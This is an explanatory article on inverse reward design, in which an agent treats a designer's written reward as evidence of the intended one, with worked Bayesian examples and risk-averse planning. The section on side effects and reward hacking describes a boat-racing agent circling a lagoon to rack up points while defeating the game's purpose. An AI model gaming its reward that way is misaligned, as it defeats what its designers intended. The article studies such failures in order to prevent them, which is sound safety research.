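# Inverse reward design: treating a designer's written reward as evidence of the intended one

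## What does it mean to treat a written reward as evidence?

In much of artificial intelligence, especially reinforcement learning, a person tells a machine what to do by writing a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. The machine then searches for the behaviour that earns the highest total. In inverse reward design (IRD), proposed by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) in the paper of that name, the machine instead treats the reward function as evidence of what its author wanted, and interprets it in light of the situations the author had in mind while writing it.

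### Alice's robot

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' running example, an engineer named Alice is building a robot that must drive to a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass lawns, so she trains a perception system to tell them apart. She then writes a reward, based on the system's labels, that favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass where possible. Once deployed, the robot comes to a stretch of lava. The perception system has never processed an image of lava, so it outputs a meaningless label, which produces an arbitrary reward, and the robot may well drive in. The paper's conference abstract gives a more everyday example, in which a designer writes a driving reward with clean roads in mind and the car goes too fast on snow.

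The robot's algorithm for pursuing rewards works correctly here. In his doctoral dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) separates failures like this from the familiar case of an algorithm that performs worse than its makers promised. Better algorithms fix poor performance, but they make a faulty goal more damaging, because a more capable system exploits the gap between the stated and intended goals more thoroughly, and because people are more likely to deploy it where it can do harm.

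Stating that gap exactly takes some vocabulary. The standard model of the robot's situation is a Markov decision process: a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward function, and a number of time steps. The environment is all of this except the reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state at each time step, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues keep to linear rewards. They describe a path $\xi$ through the environment by a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, measured quantities such as the number of grass cells crossed, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

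$$r(\xi; w) = w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

Writing a reward then comes down to choosing the weights $w$.

Suppose Alice's reward subtracts 1 point for each dirt cell and 3 for each grass cell, and adds 20 for reaching the target. A path of ten dirt cells scores 10. A shortcut over two dirt cells and three grass cells scores 9, so the robot stays on the dirt, as Alice wants. The reward also has a weight for each lava cell crossed, but no path on the maps she considered crosses lava. A lava weight of −1,000 would have produced the same driving as a weight of 0 or +5, so she had no reason to set the weight, and it stayed at 0. On a new map where only lava lies between the robot and the target, the route across the lava scores the full 20, more than any dirt path can.

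The reward Alice wrote is the *proxy reward*. The *intended reward*, which the technical papers call the true reward, captures what she wants, including a heavy penalty on lava. She may not be able to write it down. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up to the original work, the designer knows it only implicitly. The maps she had in mind or tested make up the *training environment*, and the map with lava is a *test environment*. A *literal agent* optimises the proxy as written in every environment. An IRD agent assumes Alice is more likely to write a proxy if the behaviour it leads to in the training environment scores well by the intended reward. Lava weights of −1,000 and 0 lead to identical behaviour there, so the agent cannot tell from the proxy which one she intended and has to keep both possibilities open.

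This inference doesn't show that lava is bad. In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell pointed out that, as far as the robot can tell, the strange terrain might be a magic carpet that carries it straight to the goal. The robot can infer where the reward is unreliable, but avoiding those places requires a further decision about how to plan.

### Side effects and reward hacking

The lava story is an example of what *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls a negative side effect. The designer writes a reward for one task and leaves out the rest of the environment, which implies that the rest doesn't matter. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the reward would still leave out other things the robot could damage, such as electrical sockets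 and walls.

Their other category of wrong objective is reward hacking, where the written reward permits an easy solution that scores well but defeats the purpose. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a much-cited case. Researchers trained a system on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. The system found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

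IRD treats side effects and reward hacking as one problem. In both cases, the training environment did not distinguish the proxy from other rewards the designer could have meant. With a side effect, something that matters never occurred in training. With reward hacking, two things always occurred together in training, such as winning and collecting points, so a reward for either would have produced the same behaviour. The agent then encounters an environment where one can occur without the other.

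The boat fits this account a little awkwardly, since it found the lagoon in the same game it trained on. The account works only if "training environment" means the race the researchers had pictured, which differed from the one in the software. When he spoke to Filan, Hadfield-Menell allowed the training environment to be either the one in which engineers tested and revised the reward or the designer's mental model of where the agent will go and how it will respond. The environment used for testing is known because the engineers worked in it, but an agent would have to estimate the designer's mental model.

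Another way to reduce side effects is to penalise change to the environment, though Amodei and colleagues note that a naive penalty would make the agent resist every change, including natural ones and those that other people make. They also raised the idea of an agent that is uncertain about its reward and assumes that random changes are more likely to be bad than good. IRD is closest to this last idea, and it adds an account of where the uncertainty should lie. The agent can be confident about trade-offs that the training environment tested and should be unsure about the rest.

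### Turning reward design round

The formal starting point comes from Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), whose concern in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* was nearly the opposite. They asked which reward a learning agent should have if it is to do well by some outside standard, which they call fitness, and found that other rewards can work better than fitness itself. Their simulated animal lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for every time step in which it is not hungry. Neither thirst nor drinking counts towards fitness, but the animal cannot eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst. Results peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and rewards that made quenched thirst too valuable left the animal eating too seldom.

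Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tied such gains to the agent's limitations. Their simulated bird hunts for worms at the ends of three corridors. In one experiment, it could detect a worm only when standing on the same cell. With a reward for worms alone, it ate fewer than 0.00001 worms per time step, far below the 0.006 eaten by a bird that moved at random. Adding a bonus for actions it had not taken recently raised this to 0.0745, compared with 0.1153 for an agent that could keep track of where it had already looked. In a companion experiment, the worm was always visible and the researchers varied how many steps ahead the bird could plan. The bonus helped at intermediate depths but gave no benefit from eight steps on, which was far enough to reach any worm. These results suggest that a designer has reason to write a reward that differs from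 her own goal when the agent is too limited to pursue that goal directly.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues adopt this *reward design problem* and define it by four components: the intended reward, an environment, a set of proxy rewards to choose from, and a model of how the agent will behave under each proxy. The designer must pick a proxy that leads the agent to score well on the intended reward. In the earlier work, a shrewd designer uses the proxy to compensate for the agent's limitations. IRD instead assumes that the designer is limited and that the proxy differs from the intended reward because people make mistakes.

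The inverse problem has the same components, but the intended reward is the unknown. The agent has the proxy, the training environment, the set of proxies the designer could have written and the model of agent behaviour. It must infer which reward is the intended one within a *hypothesis space*, the set of reward functions it considers possible. The result is a *posterior*, a probability distribution over those functions given the observed proxy. Computing it requires a probability model of how designers choose a proxy.

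IRD evaluates a proxy by the behaviour it produces, so the proxy does not have to resemble the intended reward. An IRD agent given the thirst penalty from the grid experiment need not infer that the designer cares about thirst, provided its model of agent behaviour includes the weakness the penalty was meant to offset.

IRD is related to an older problem, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites Ng and Russell's definition of IRL as using measurements of an actor's behaviour over time to determine the reward function that the actor is optimising. For example, an IRL system that observes someone's mornings can work out that the person values coffee. IRD also tries to infer a reward function, but it uses the designer's written reward as evidence instead of an actor's behaviour.

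| Problem | Given | To find |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | environment, reward | behaviour |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | environment, behaviour | the reward behind the behaviour |
| Reward design | training environment, intended reward | proxy reward |
| Inverse reward design | training environment, proxy reward | intended reward |

A reward function returns a number in any environment, even one with lava fields its author never imagined, so it is easy to trust too far. IRD treats the proxy only as a claim about which behaviour is good in the training environment. The proxy is then not very different from a demonstration, which is also tied to the environment where it was given, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an IRL algorithm as one of their approximations. They regard the two methods as complementary. Hadfield-Menell argued to Filan that rewards are worth using even when demonstrations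 are available. The field settled on reward functions as a way to communicate goals for good reason, he said, because they probably carry a lot of information about what people want.

### Reading a reward the way people read sentences

Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are. The sentence does not literally imply this, but the hearer reasons that a speaker who meant all the apples would have said so. Linguists call this pragmatic interpretation. Recent models of it, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe them, start with a literal listener who takes words by their shared definitions. A speaker chooses words to convey a meaning to that listener, and a pragmatic listener infers from the words what the speaker probably meant. In IRD, the designer plays the speaker. She chooses a reward by anticipating what a literal agent would do with it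 in the training environment, and the IRD agent infers from her choice what reward she probably intended.

The analogy explains why only some omissions are informative. Suppose Alice had set the same penalty for grass as for dirt. Her training maps were full of grass, so if she had minded the robot driving over it, she would have seen this happen and raised the penalty. Equal penalties are therefore decent evidence that she doesn't mind. The missing penalty for lava isn't evidence of this kind, because the training maps had no lava and no penalty for it would have changed what she saw.

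Filan asked how far this reasoning should go. A designer who knew that the agent would interpret her reward might write a different one, and the agent could then allow for that too. Hadfield-Menell replied that the model is meant for people who are not thinking that hard, and that a designer who notices a gap should add the missing terrain to the training environment. This answer is sensible for the lava example, but it leaves out designers who write strategically, for instance because they have interests of their own.

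Filan's other doubt was about predictability. The text editor Emacs displays whatever he types, while Google's search engine tries to infer what he means, and he would prefer a system with a large impact on the world to be more like Emacs. Hadfield-Menell replied that in complex settings "predictable" often means "predictably bad". This is a good argument when the designer cannot foresee what the agent will encounter, which is the situation IRD addresses. But if she can foresee it, the literal agent's predictability is still an advantage, because she can work out what it will do and correct the reward beforehand.

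IRD is a kind of assistance game, in which a person and an agent act in a shared environment and receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what that payoff is. The agent starts with a probability distribution over possible payoffs and learns from what the person does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out the basic version in 2016, and *AssistanceZero* (2025) and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) use essentially the same definition. Because the payoff is shared, the agent has no competing interests and the person has a reason to teach it. IRD has two turns. In the first, the designer sees the training environment and writes a proxy reward. In the second, the agent acts in a new environment that the designer does not know in advance. The agent treats the written reward as evidence about a payoff it never observes, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the written reward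 is the payoff.

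## How is the intended reward inferred from the written one?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy reward if it leads to behaviour in the training environment that scores well under her intended reward. The agent uses this assumption to calculate how probable each proxy would be under each possible intended reward. It then uses Bayes' rule to infer how probable each intended reward is, given the proxy it received.

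### The observation model

The model starts with what the designer expects the agent to do. Given proxy weights $\tilde w$ and the training environment $\tilde M$, she expects it to follow a path $\xi$ with probability

$$\pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\tilde w^\top \phi(\xi)\right)$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "proportional to". Each path's probability is its right-hand side divided by the total for all paths, so the probabilities add up to one. Because of the exponential, a path that earns one more point of proxy reward than another is about 2.7 times as likely. The agent the designer imagines mostly takes the best path but sometimes takes a slightly worse one. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning call this the maximum-entropy model.

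Suppose Alice's robot can reach its target by crossing either four dirt cells or two grass cells. Her proxy subtracts 1 for each dirt cell and 3 for each grass cell. The routes score −4 and −6, so she expects the robot to take the dirt route 88 percent of the time. On average it will cross about 3.5 dirt cells and 0.24 grass cells. These averages are the *feature expectations* of the proxy, written $\tilde\phi$.

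The *observation model* then gives the probability that a designer whose intended reward has weights $w^*$ writes the proxy $\tilde w$:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\right)$$

The product $w^{*\top}\tilde\phi$ is the expected intended return, meaning the average total that the proxy's behaviour earns under the reward the designer intended. The *rationality parameter* $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks a proxy with a high expected intended return. At $\beta = 0$ she is equally likely to write any proxy, whatever she wants. As $\beta$ grows, the probability that she writes one of the best available proxies approaches 1. *Active Inverse Reward Design* warns that $\beta$ may need tuning for each application, because too low a value wastes information and too high a value can lead to overfitting.

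The proxy's weights affect the right-hand side only through $\tilde\phi$, so the intended reward can have a different form from the proxy. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, the proxies are weighted sums of features, but the intended reward can be any function for which the agent can carry out the inference.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe (2026)* leaves the training environment out of its account of faulty rewards. It models the proxy as an approximation of the true reward that is statistically independent of the environment, given the true reward. An agent that assumed only this would have no reason to trust Alice's grass weight more than her lava weight.

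Two later papers, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) and *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), simplify the model by assuming that the agent always takes the single best path for its proxy. The calculations below make the same assumption to keep the numbers easy to check.

### Working backwards

Bayes' rule turns the observation model into a posterior over intended rewards:

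$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi_v\right) dv$$

Here $w$ is a candidate for the intended reward, and $P(w)$ is the prior, the probability the agent gave that candidate before it saw the proxy. The fraction is the likelihood, the probability that a designer who wanted $w$ would have written this proxy. The *normalising constant* $\tilde Z(w)$ integrates over every proxy $v$ she could have written, and $\tilde\phi_v$ denotes the feature expectations for $v$. If she could have written only a few proxies, the integral becomes a sum.

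Suppose the training map offers route A, with four dirt cells, and route B, with two grass cells. Alice can write either a proxy that leads to A or one that leads to B. The agent considers four candidates for the intended reward, each with a prior of 0.25. Two of them penalise grass three times as heavily as dirt, and two penalise grass and dirt equally. Within each pair, one candidate penalises lava and the other does not. Suppose also that $\beta = 1$ and that Alice writes the proxy that leads to A.

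| Candidate weights (dirt, grass, lava) | Return on A | Return on B | Probability of writing the A proxy | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −3, 0) | −4 | −6 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| (−1, −3, −10) | −4 | −6 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| (−1, −1, 0) | −4 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| (−1, −1, −10) | −4 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The 0.88 is $e^{-4} / (e^{-4} + e^{-6})$, and the 0.12 is $e^{-4} / (e^{-4} + e^{-2})$. Since the four priors are equal, the posterior probabilities are the likelihoods rescaled to sum to one.

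The agent now gives a probability of 0.88 that Alice minds grass more than dirt, up from 0.5. With a more reliable designer, this probability would rise to 0.98 at $\beta = 2$ and practically 1 at $\beta = 5$. The probability that she minds lava stays at 0.5 for every $\beta$, because neither route has any lava on it.

The agent's belief about lava therefore depends on its prior. If it had started with a 10 percent probability that lava is bad, independent of its beliefs about grass, it would have ended with the same probability. *Active Inverse Reward Design* lists as a limitation that the agent cannot infer the weight of a feature that is absent from training.

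The limitation may not hold when the prior links features. Suppose the agent initially assumes that people who mind grass usually mind lava too. It gives (−1, −3, −10) and (−1, −1, 0) a prior of 0.4 each and the other two candidates 0.1 each. The same proxy now raises the probability of a lava penalty from 0.5 to 0.73, although no lava entered the calculation. This conclusion is only as good as the assumed link between grass and lava. A NIPS 2017 reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what to do about the prior, and expected no universal answer. Jerry Zhi-Yang He and Anca Dragan use a uniform prior.

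### Do similar rewards get equal probability?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say informally that two reward functions that would produce similar behaviour in training should count as equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote. This is a good guide to the method, but whether it is exactly true depends on the rewards in question.

If two proxy rewards have the same feature expectations, the designer is equally likely to write either one, and the agent draws exactly the same conclusions from both. For example, Alice was equally likely to give lava a weight of 0 or −1,000, so the agent learns the same thing from either weight.

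Intended rewards that make the same route best are only approximately interchangeable, because the likelihood of the written reward also depends on how much better that route is. Doubling the candidate (−1, −3) for dirt and grass to (−2, −6) keeps A the best route, but A now beats B by four points instead of two, and the likelihood of the proxy that leads to A rises from 0.88 to 0.98. A candidate of (−1, −2.1) also makes A the best route, but by only 0.2 points, and the likelihood is 0.55. A designer who barely cares which route the robot takes is nearly as likely to write the wrong proxy as the right one, so receiving the right one is weak evidence for that candidate.

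Because $\beta$ and $w$ enter the likelihood only as a product, doubling the weights has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. The agent therefore can't tell from the proxy alone whether the designer cares a great deal about grass or cares moderately and chooses her proxies more carefully. Fixing $\beta$ removes this ambiguity by assumption, but it leaves open whether any value describes real designers.

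Two candidates are certain to tie if the difference between their returns is the same for every behaviour the proxies could have produced in training. For (−1, −3, 0) and (−1, −3, −10), the difference is zero on both routes.

A tie of this kind also accounts for IRD's treatment of reward hacking. In one of the test worlds that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built, the robot has two sensors, each of which labels every cell as grass, dirt or target. In training the sensors always agree. If the weights for a grass cell are $a$ on the first sensor's label and $b$ on the second's, a path over $n$ grass cells earns

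$$a n + b n = (a + b)\, n$$

Only the sum $a + b$ affects the return of any training path, so only the sum affects the likelihood. Weights of (−3, 0), (0, −3), (−1.5, −1.5) and (−13, 10) all have the same likelihood. The agent can learn that the total penalty for grass is 3 points, but for any given total, its beliefs about how the points are divided between the sensors stay the same as in the prior.

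The division of weight between the sensors starts to matter when they disagree. The test world has lava cells that look like grass to the first sensor and like the target to the second. Suppose Alice's proxy gives 20 points for the target and −3 for grass, with all the weight on the second sensor. A literal agent expects 20 points from such a cell. If she had put the same weights on the first sensor, it would expect −3, and if she had split them equally, 8.5. The IRD agent has no evidence from training that favours any of these figures, so it can recognise that its estimate for these cells is unreliable while still being fairly sure about cells on which the sensors agree.

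### What the normalising constant does

The inference depends on the normalising constant $\tilde Z(w)$. The other factor, $\exp(\beta w^\top \tilde\phi)$, measures only how well the proxy's behaviour does under $w$. In the example, all four candidates give route A a return of −4, so they would all score the same without $\tilde Z(w)$, and the agent would learn nothing about grass. The evidence about grass comes from how A compares with B, and B appears only in $\tilde Z(w)$.

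Without the constant, the agent would also favour rewards that assign high values to everything. A candidate that assigns 1 point to each cell of dirt or grass gives route A a return of 4, and its raw score is almost 3,000 times that of (−1, −3). With the constant, both candidates score 0.88, because A's return is two points higher than B's under each.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state this property as a proposition: if every path's features in the training environment shift by the same vector $\phi_0$, the posterior stays the same. The proof is short. Shifting every path equally changes all their returns by the same amount, so the agent behaves as before under each proxy, and each proxy's feature expectations simply move by $\phi_0$. The shift then multiplies the numerator and the normalising constant by the same factor:

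$$\frac{\exp\left(\beta w^\top (\tilde\phi + \phi_0)\right)}{\int \exp\left(\beta w^\top (\tilde\phi_v + \phi_0)\right) dv} = \frac{\exp\left(\beta w^\top \phi_0\right) \exp\left(\beta w^\top \tilde\phi\right)}{\exp\left(\beta w^\top \phi_0\right) \int \exp\left(\beta w^\top \tilde\phi_v\right) dv} = \frac{\exp\left(\beta w^\top \tilde\phi\right)}{\int \exp\left(\beta w^\top \tilde\phi_v\right) dv}$$

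On the map, this could be a three-cell dirt driveway that every route has to use. Route A now has seven dirt cells, and route B has three dirt cells and two grass cells. Under (−1, −3), the returns fall to −7 and −9, but they still differ by two points and the likelihood is still 0.88.

If there is one lava cell in the driveway instead, the robot has to cross it on every training route, and the agent still learns nothing about lava. Under the candidate (−1, −3, −10), both routes lose ten points, so the difference between them doesn't change. Alice's choice can reveal something about a feature's weight only if the feature varies between the routes her proxies could have produced.

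The proposition applies when every path's feature totals shift by the same amount. Adding a constant to a feature at every time step does this only if all paths have the same number of steps, as they do in the 2017 paper, which fixes that number in advance. In a task that ends as soon as the robot reaches its destination, the same change would add more to long paths than to short ones, and the posterior could change.

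### Why the constant is hard to compute

As in most applications of Bayes' rule, the agent doesn't need to compute the constant that makes the posterior add up to one. That constant is a total over all candidate intended rewards, so it is the same for every candidate and cancels in standard sampling methods, which compare candidates two at a time. Ratner and colleagues use the Metropolis algorithm, which moves through the space of candidates and decides on each step using the ratio of two posterior values.

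$\tilde Z(w)$ does not cancel, because it differs between candidates. It is a total over proxies, with the intended reward held fixed. The two constants are easy to mix up. The NIPS reviewer who asked about the prior in the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also objected that the integral should run over intended rewards, and worried that there was a confusion at the core of the paper. After the authors' reply, the reviewer wrote that the section was now much clearer and changed the score.

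Computing $\tilde Z(w)$ exactly requires solving a planning problem for every proxy Alice could have written, to find how the agent would behave under it. With twenty features and ten possible weights for each, there are already $10^{20}$ proxies. The 2017 paper describes the likelihood as *doubly intractable*, a term statisticians normally use when one constant they cannot compute contains another. Here, computing the inner constant also involves running a planner.

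The planning can at least be reused, because how the agent behaves under a proxy does not depend on what Alice really wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* computes a set of paths for each proxy once, stores them, and uses them to score every candidate. This makes the exact calculation possible when the set of proxies is small. For its only experiment running full IRD with every reward available as a proxy, the paper reduces the number of rewards from a million to 10,000.

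The time needed to solve 10,000 planning problems depends on the planner. In He and Dragan's simplified driving task, the planner produces 2.57 trajectories per second one at a time and about 158 per second in batches of 500. At those rates, 10,000 proxies would take a little over an hour one at a time or about a minute in batches. Batching relies on a simulator whose motion and rewards are differentiable, and He and Dragan note that it is not available for planning problems in general.

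### Approximating it with sampled proxies

Instead of going through every proxy, the agent can draw a random sample of $N$ and plan for those. Ratner and colleagues draw weights from a unit hypercube, meaning that each weight lies between fixed limits one unit apart, and average the results. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a sum with one extra term:

$$\hat Z(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp(\beta w^\top \phi_i) + \exp(\beta w^\top \phi_w)$$

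Here $\phi_i$ contains the feature totals from optimising the $i$-th sampled proxy, and $\phi_w$ contains those from optimising the candidate $w$. Taking the sum instead of the average makes no difference to the sampled part, because a factor common to all candidates cancels.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say only that they found the extra term helpful in practice, but the two-route map suggests a reason. Suppose the agent samples a single proxy, and it leads to route A. Without the extra term, the estimated constant for every candidate is $e^{-4}$, every likelihood is 1, and the agent learns nothing, because the sample contains no proxy that leads to route B. With the extra term, the estimate for each candidate also includes the behaviour that scores highest under that candidate. For (−1, −1) that is route B, and the likelihood drops to the correct 0.12. For (−1, −3) it is route A again,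 which gives 0.5. The posterior is then 0.40, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.10, not far from the exact values, even with a sample of one.

One copy of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prints the extra term as $w^\top \phi_w$, with no exponential and no $\beta$, while another prints it as given above. The version without the exponential has to be a misprint. For the candidate (−1, −3), the term would equal −4, which outweighs the small positive numbers in the rest of the sum and makes the likelihood negative. That version would also break the invariance, because shifting the features would add to this term but multiply all the others.

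The extra term requires more planning. The agent can plan for the sampled proxies in advance, but it must plan again for every new candidate that the Metropolis algorithm or a similar method proposes. He and Dragan found that this slowed inference greatly. They still include the candidate in the sum, but multiply its weights by the feature totals of the observed proxy, which the agent already has, so in the notation above $\exp(\beta w^\top \tilde\phi)$ replaces $\exp(\beta w^\top \phi_w)$. This keeps the estimated likelihood from exceeding 1, but it doesn't add the behaviour that the candidate rewards most. In the example with one sampled proxy, it would give every candidate a likelihood of 0.5, and the agent would again learn nothing. With a large and varied sample, the two versions should differ much less, because some sampled proxy will probably produce behaviour close to what each candidate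 rewards most.

Both the exact constant and the sampled one count proxies separately even when they lead to the same route. If Alice had four proxies to choose from and three of them led to A, receiving one of those three would be weaker evidence, since she might easily have picked one by accident. The posterior in the example would be 0.38, 0.38, 0.12 and 0.12. The agent therefore also has to assume which proxies the designer was choosing from, and its conclusions depend on that assumption.

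### Borrowing the constant from inverse reinforcement learning

The other approximation avoids the list of proxies altogether. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the total over proxies with a total over all the paths the agent could take in the training environment:

$$Z(w) = \left(\int \exp\left(w^\top \phi(\xi)\right) d\xi\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \hat P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\right)}{Z(w)}$$

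This is the constant from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, raised to the power $\beta$. Taking the power outside the whole fraction makes the formula easier to interpret:

$$\hat P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \left(\frac{\exp\left(w^\top \tilde\phi\right)}{\int \exp\left(w^\top \phi(\xi)\right) d\xi}\right)^{\beta}$$

The part in brackets is the probability that a person who wanted $w$ would demonstrate a path with features $\tilde\phi$. Multiplying $\beta$ such probabilities together gives the probability of $\beta$ separate demonstrations. The agent therefore plans in the training environment with Alice's proxy, records the resulting feature expectations, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if she had given $\beta$ demonstrations with those features. The more it trusts her as a designer, the more demonstrations it assumes.

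The substitution preserves the important properties. Lava cells that no training path can reach affect neither the numerator nor the integral, so the lava weight is as uncertain as before. When sensors always agree, we can still infer only the sum of their weights. The invariance to shifted features also holds, because the shift multiplies the integral by $\exp(w^\top \phi_0)$, and raising this to the power $\beta$ gives the factor that appears in the numerator.

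On the two-route map with $\beta = 1$, the approximation gives the same answer as the full calculation because there is one proxy for each path. On a real map, the two can differ because the approximation integrates over all paths, including detours that no proxy would lead the agent to take, and counts each path once no matter how many proxies lead to it.

In the observation model, a high $\beta$ means that Alice made one choice very carefully, whereas in the approximation it means that she gave many demonstrations, each with the same ordinary care. At $\beta = 10$, the full calculation gives the candidates (−1, −3) and (−2, −6) practically the same likelihood, because a designer that careful would almost never write the wrong proxy under either of them. The approximation gives them 0.28 and 0.83. Someone who cared only moderately would probably have taken the grass at least once in ten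 demonstrations, so ten flawless ones point to someone who cares more. But Alice gave no demonstrations, and the preference for larger weights comes only from treating her as if she had. That preference also depends on the assumption that the agent always takes the best route. If Alice expects it to choose grass 12 percent of the time, as in the maximum-entropy model, the imagined demonstrations include some grass and no longer favour ever larger weights.

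## How does the agent plan with an uncertain reward, and does that prevent harm?

After the inference, Alice's robot is fairly sure that she minds grass more than dirt, but it still gives equal probability to a lava weight of 0 and a lava weight of −10. Suppose it must now choose between two routes on a new map. The short route crosses one dirt cell and one lava cell, and the detour crosses eight dirt cells. Every candidate for the intended reward gives dirt a weight of −1, and both routes end at the target, so the lava weight is the only uncertainty in comparing them.

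Alice's proxy gives lava a weight of 0, so an agent that takes it literally scores the short route at −1 and the detour at −8, and drives across the lava. Whether an IRD agent does better depends on how it uses its posterior over rewards to choose a route.

### Planning with the average reward

The simplest approach is to maximise expected reward, which means averaging each path's return over the posterior. The features of a path don't depend on the weights, so for linear rewards

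$$\mathbb{E}\left[w^\top \phi(\xi)\right] = \mathbb{E}[w]^\top \phi(\xi)$$

The agent can therefore average the weights and plan with the average. It will behave exactly like an agent that is certain the average reward is the intended one. For Alice's robot, the average lava weight is −5. The short route scores −6, which is still higher than the longer route's −8, so the robot crosses the lava.

This planner uses the average of the posterior but ignores its spread. It makes the same plan when the lava weight is certainly −5 as when it is equally likely to be 0 or −10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reject the planner because it ignores the agent's uncertainty, which slightly overstates the problem, since a change in the posterior can still change the average and therefore the plan. If the possible lava penalty were 100 points instead of 10, the short route would average −51 and the robot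 would take the detour.

It is debatable whether this is a fault. If the candidates' weights measured exactly how much Alice stood to lose, and their probabilities were right, the average would already weigh large losses correctly, and maximising it would be the right choice under ordinary decision theory. But the training map had no lava, so the robot's probabilities for lava come entirely from its prior. If that prior is symmetric around zero, lava's average weight is 0, and the robot drives into it just as the literal agent does. The main reason for extra caution is that nobody has good grounds for choosing this part of the prior.

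### Planning for the worst case

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use *risk-averse planning*, which looks for a plan that does acceptably under the unfavourable rewards in the posterior. The agent draws a set of weight vectors $\{w_i\}$ from the posterior and picks the path with the best return under whichever of them is least favourable to it:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

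The short route returns −11 under its least favourable candidate reward, the one that penalises lava. The detour returns −8 under every candidate, so the robot takes the detour.

| Planner | Short route over lava | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | −1 | −8 | lava |
| Mean | −6 | −8 | lava |
| Worst case | −11 | −8 | detour |

The same rule handles the two sensors that agree in training but disagree about lava. A cell that only one sensor labels as the target could be worth 20 or −3, but a cell that both label as the target is certainly worth 20. The worst-case planner heads for the second cell unless it is much farther away.

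A more cautious version takes the minimum separately for every state $s_t$ on the path:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \sum_{t}\ \min_{i}\ \phi(s_t)^\top w_i$$

The two versions can produce different plans when there is more than one unknown. Suppose a path crosses one cell of lava and one of ice. One candidate reward gives lava a weight of −10 and ice 0, and the other gives ice −10 and lava 0. Each candidate gives the whole path a total of −10, so the whole-path planner's worst case is −10. The per-step planner uses the first candidate for the lava cell and the second for the ice cell, and gets −20, a total that neither candidate gives because neither penalises both. If a detour scored −15, the whole-path planner would cross both hazards and the per-step planner would take the detour.

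The per-step version is easier to compute. It gives every state a single number, as an ordinary reward function does, so any standard planner can use it. In the whole-path version, which candidate is worst depends on the rest of the path, so the problem is no longer a Markov decision process. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest solving it with linear programming.

Both versions also depend on how many weight vectors the agent samples. If vectors that penalize lava make up only 1 percent of the posterior, 10 samples have about a 10 percent chance of including one. With 100 samples the chance is 63 percent, and with 1,000 it is close to certain. The same beliefs can therefore lead to more or less cautious behavior, depending on what looks like a computational setting.

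### Choosing a reference point

Worst-case planning also has a problem that averaging avoids. Adding the same constant to every path's reward doesn't change which path is best under a single reward function. But the worst-case planner compares rewards across candidate reward functions, so adding a different constant to each function can change which one gives a path its lowest reward.

We can see this in Alice's example by choosing one of the two routes and subtracting its return from both routes' returns under each candidate reward.

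| Returns measured from | Short route, if lava is harmless / harmful | Detour, if lava is harmless / harmful | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero, as written | −1 / −11 | −8 / −8 | detour |
| the short route | 0 / 0 | −7 / +3 | lava |
| the detour | +7 / −3 | 0 / 0 | detour |

Each candidate reward still ranks the two routes as it did before, and by the same margin. Yet the planner crosses the lava when the lava route serves as the zero, because the detour might turn out seven points worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the general problem with two actions. If the features are encoded so that one action has all zeros, the agent will always choose it unless the other action is better under every weight vector in the sample. Zeros in a feature encoding are usually arbitrary, so this is clearly undesirable. The problem arises only in the planner, since IRD's inference gives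 the same posterior when all the training features shift by a constant.

They conclude that rewards need a reference point, and they try three.

The first is the *initial state*. The agent sets the features of its starting state to zero, so that being there has the same value under every candidate reward. If the rest of the map is very uncertain, the agent will stay where it is, or try to. If Alice's robot starts on dirt, dirt now counts as 0 and lava as either +1 or −9. The worst possible total is −9 for the short route and 0 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

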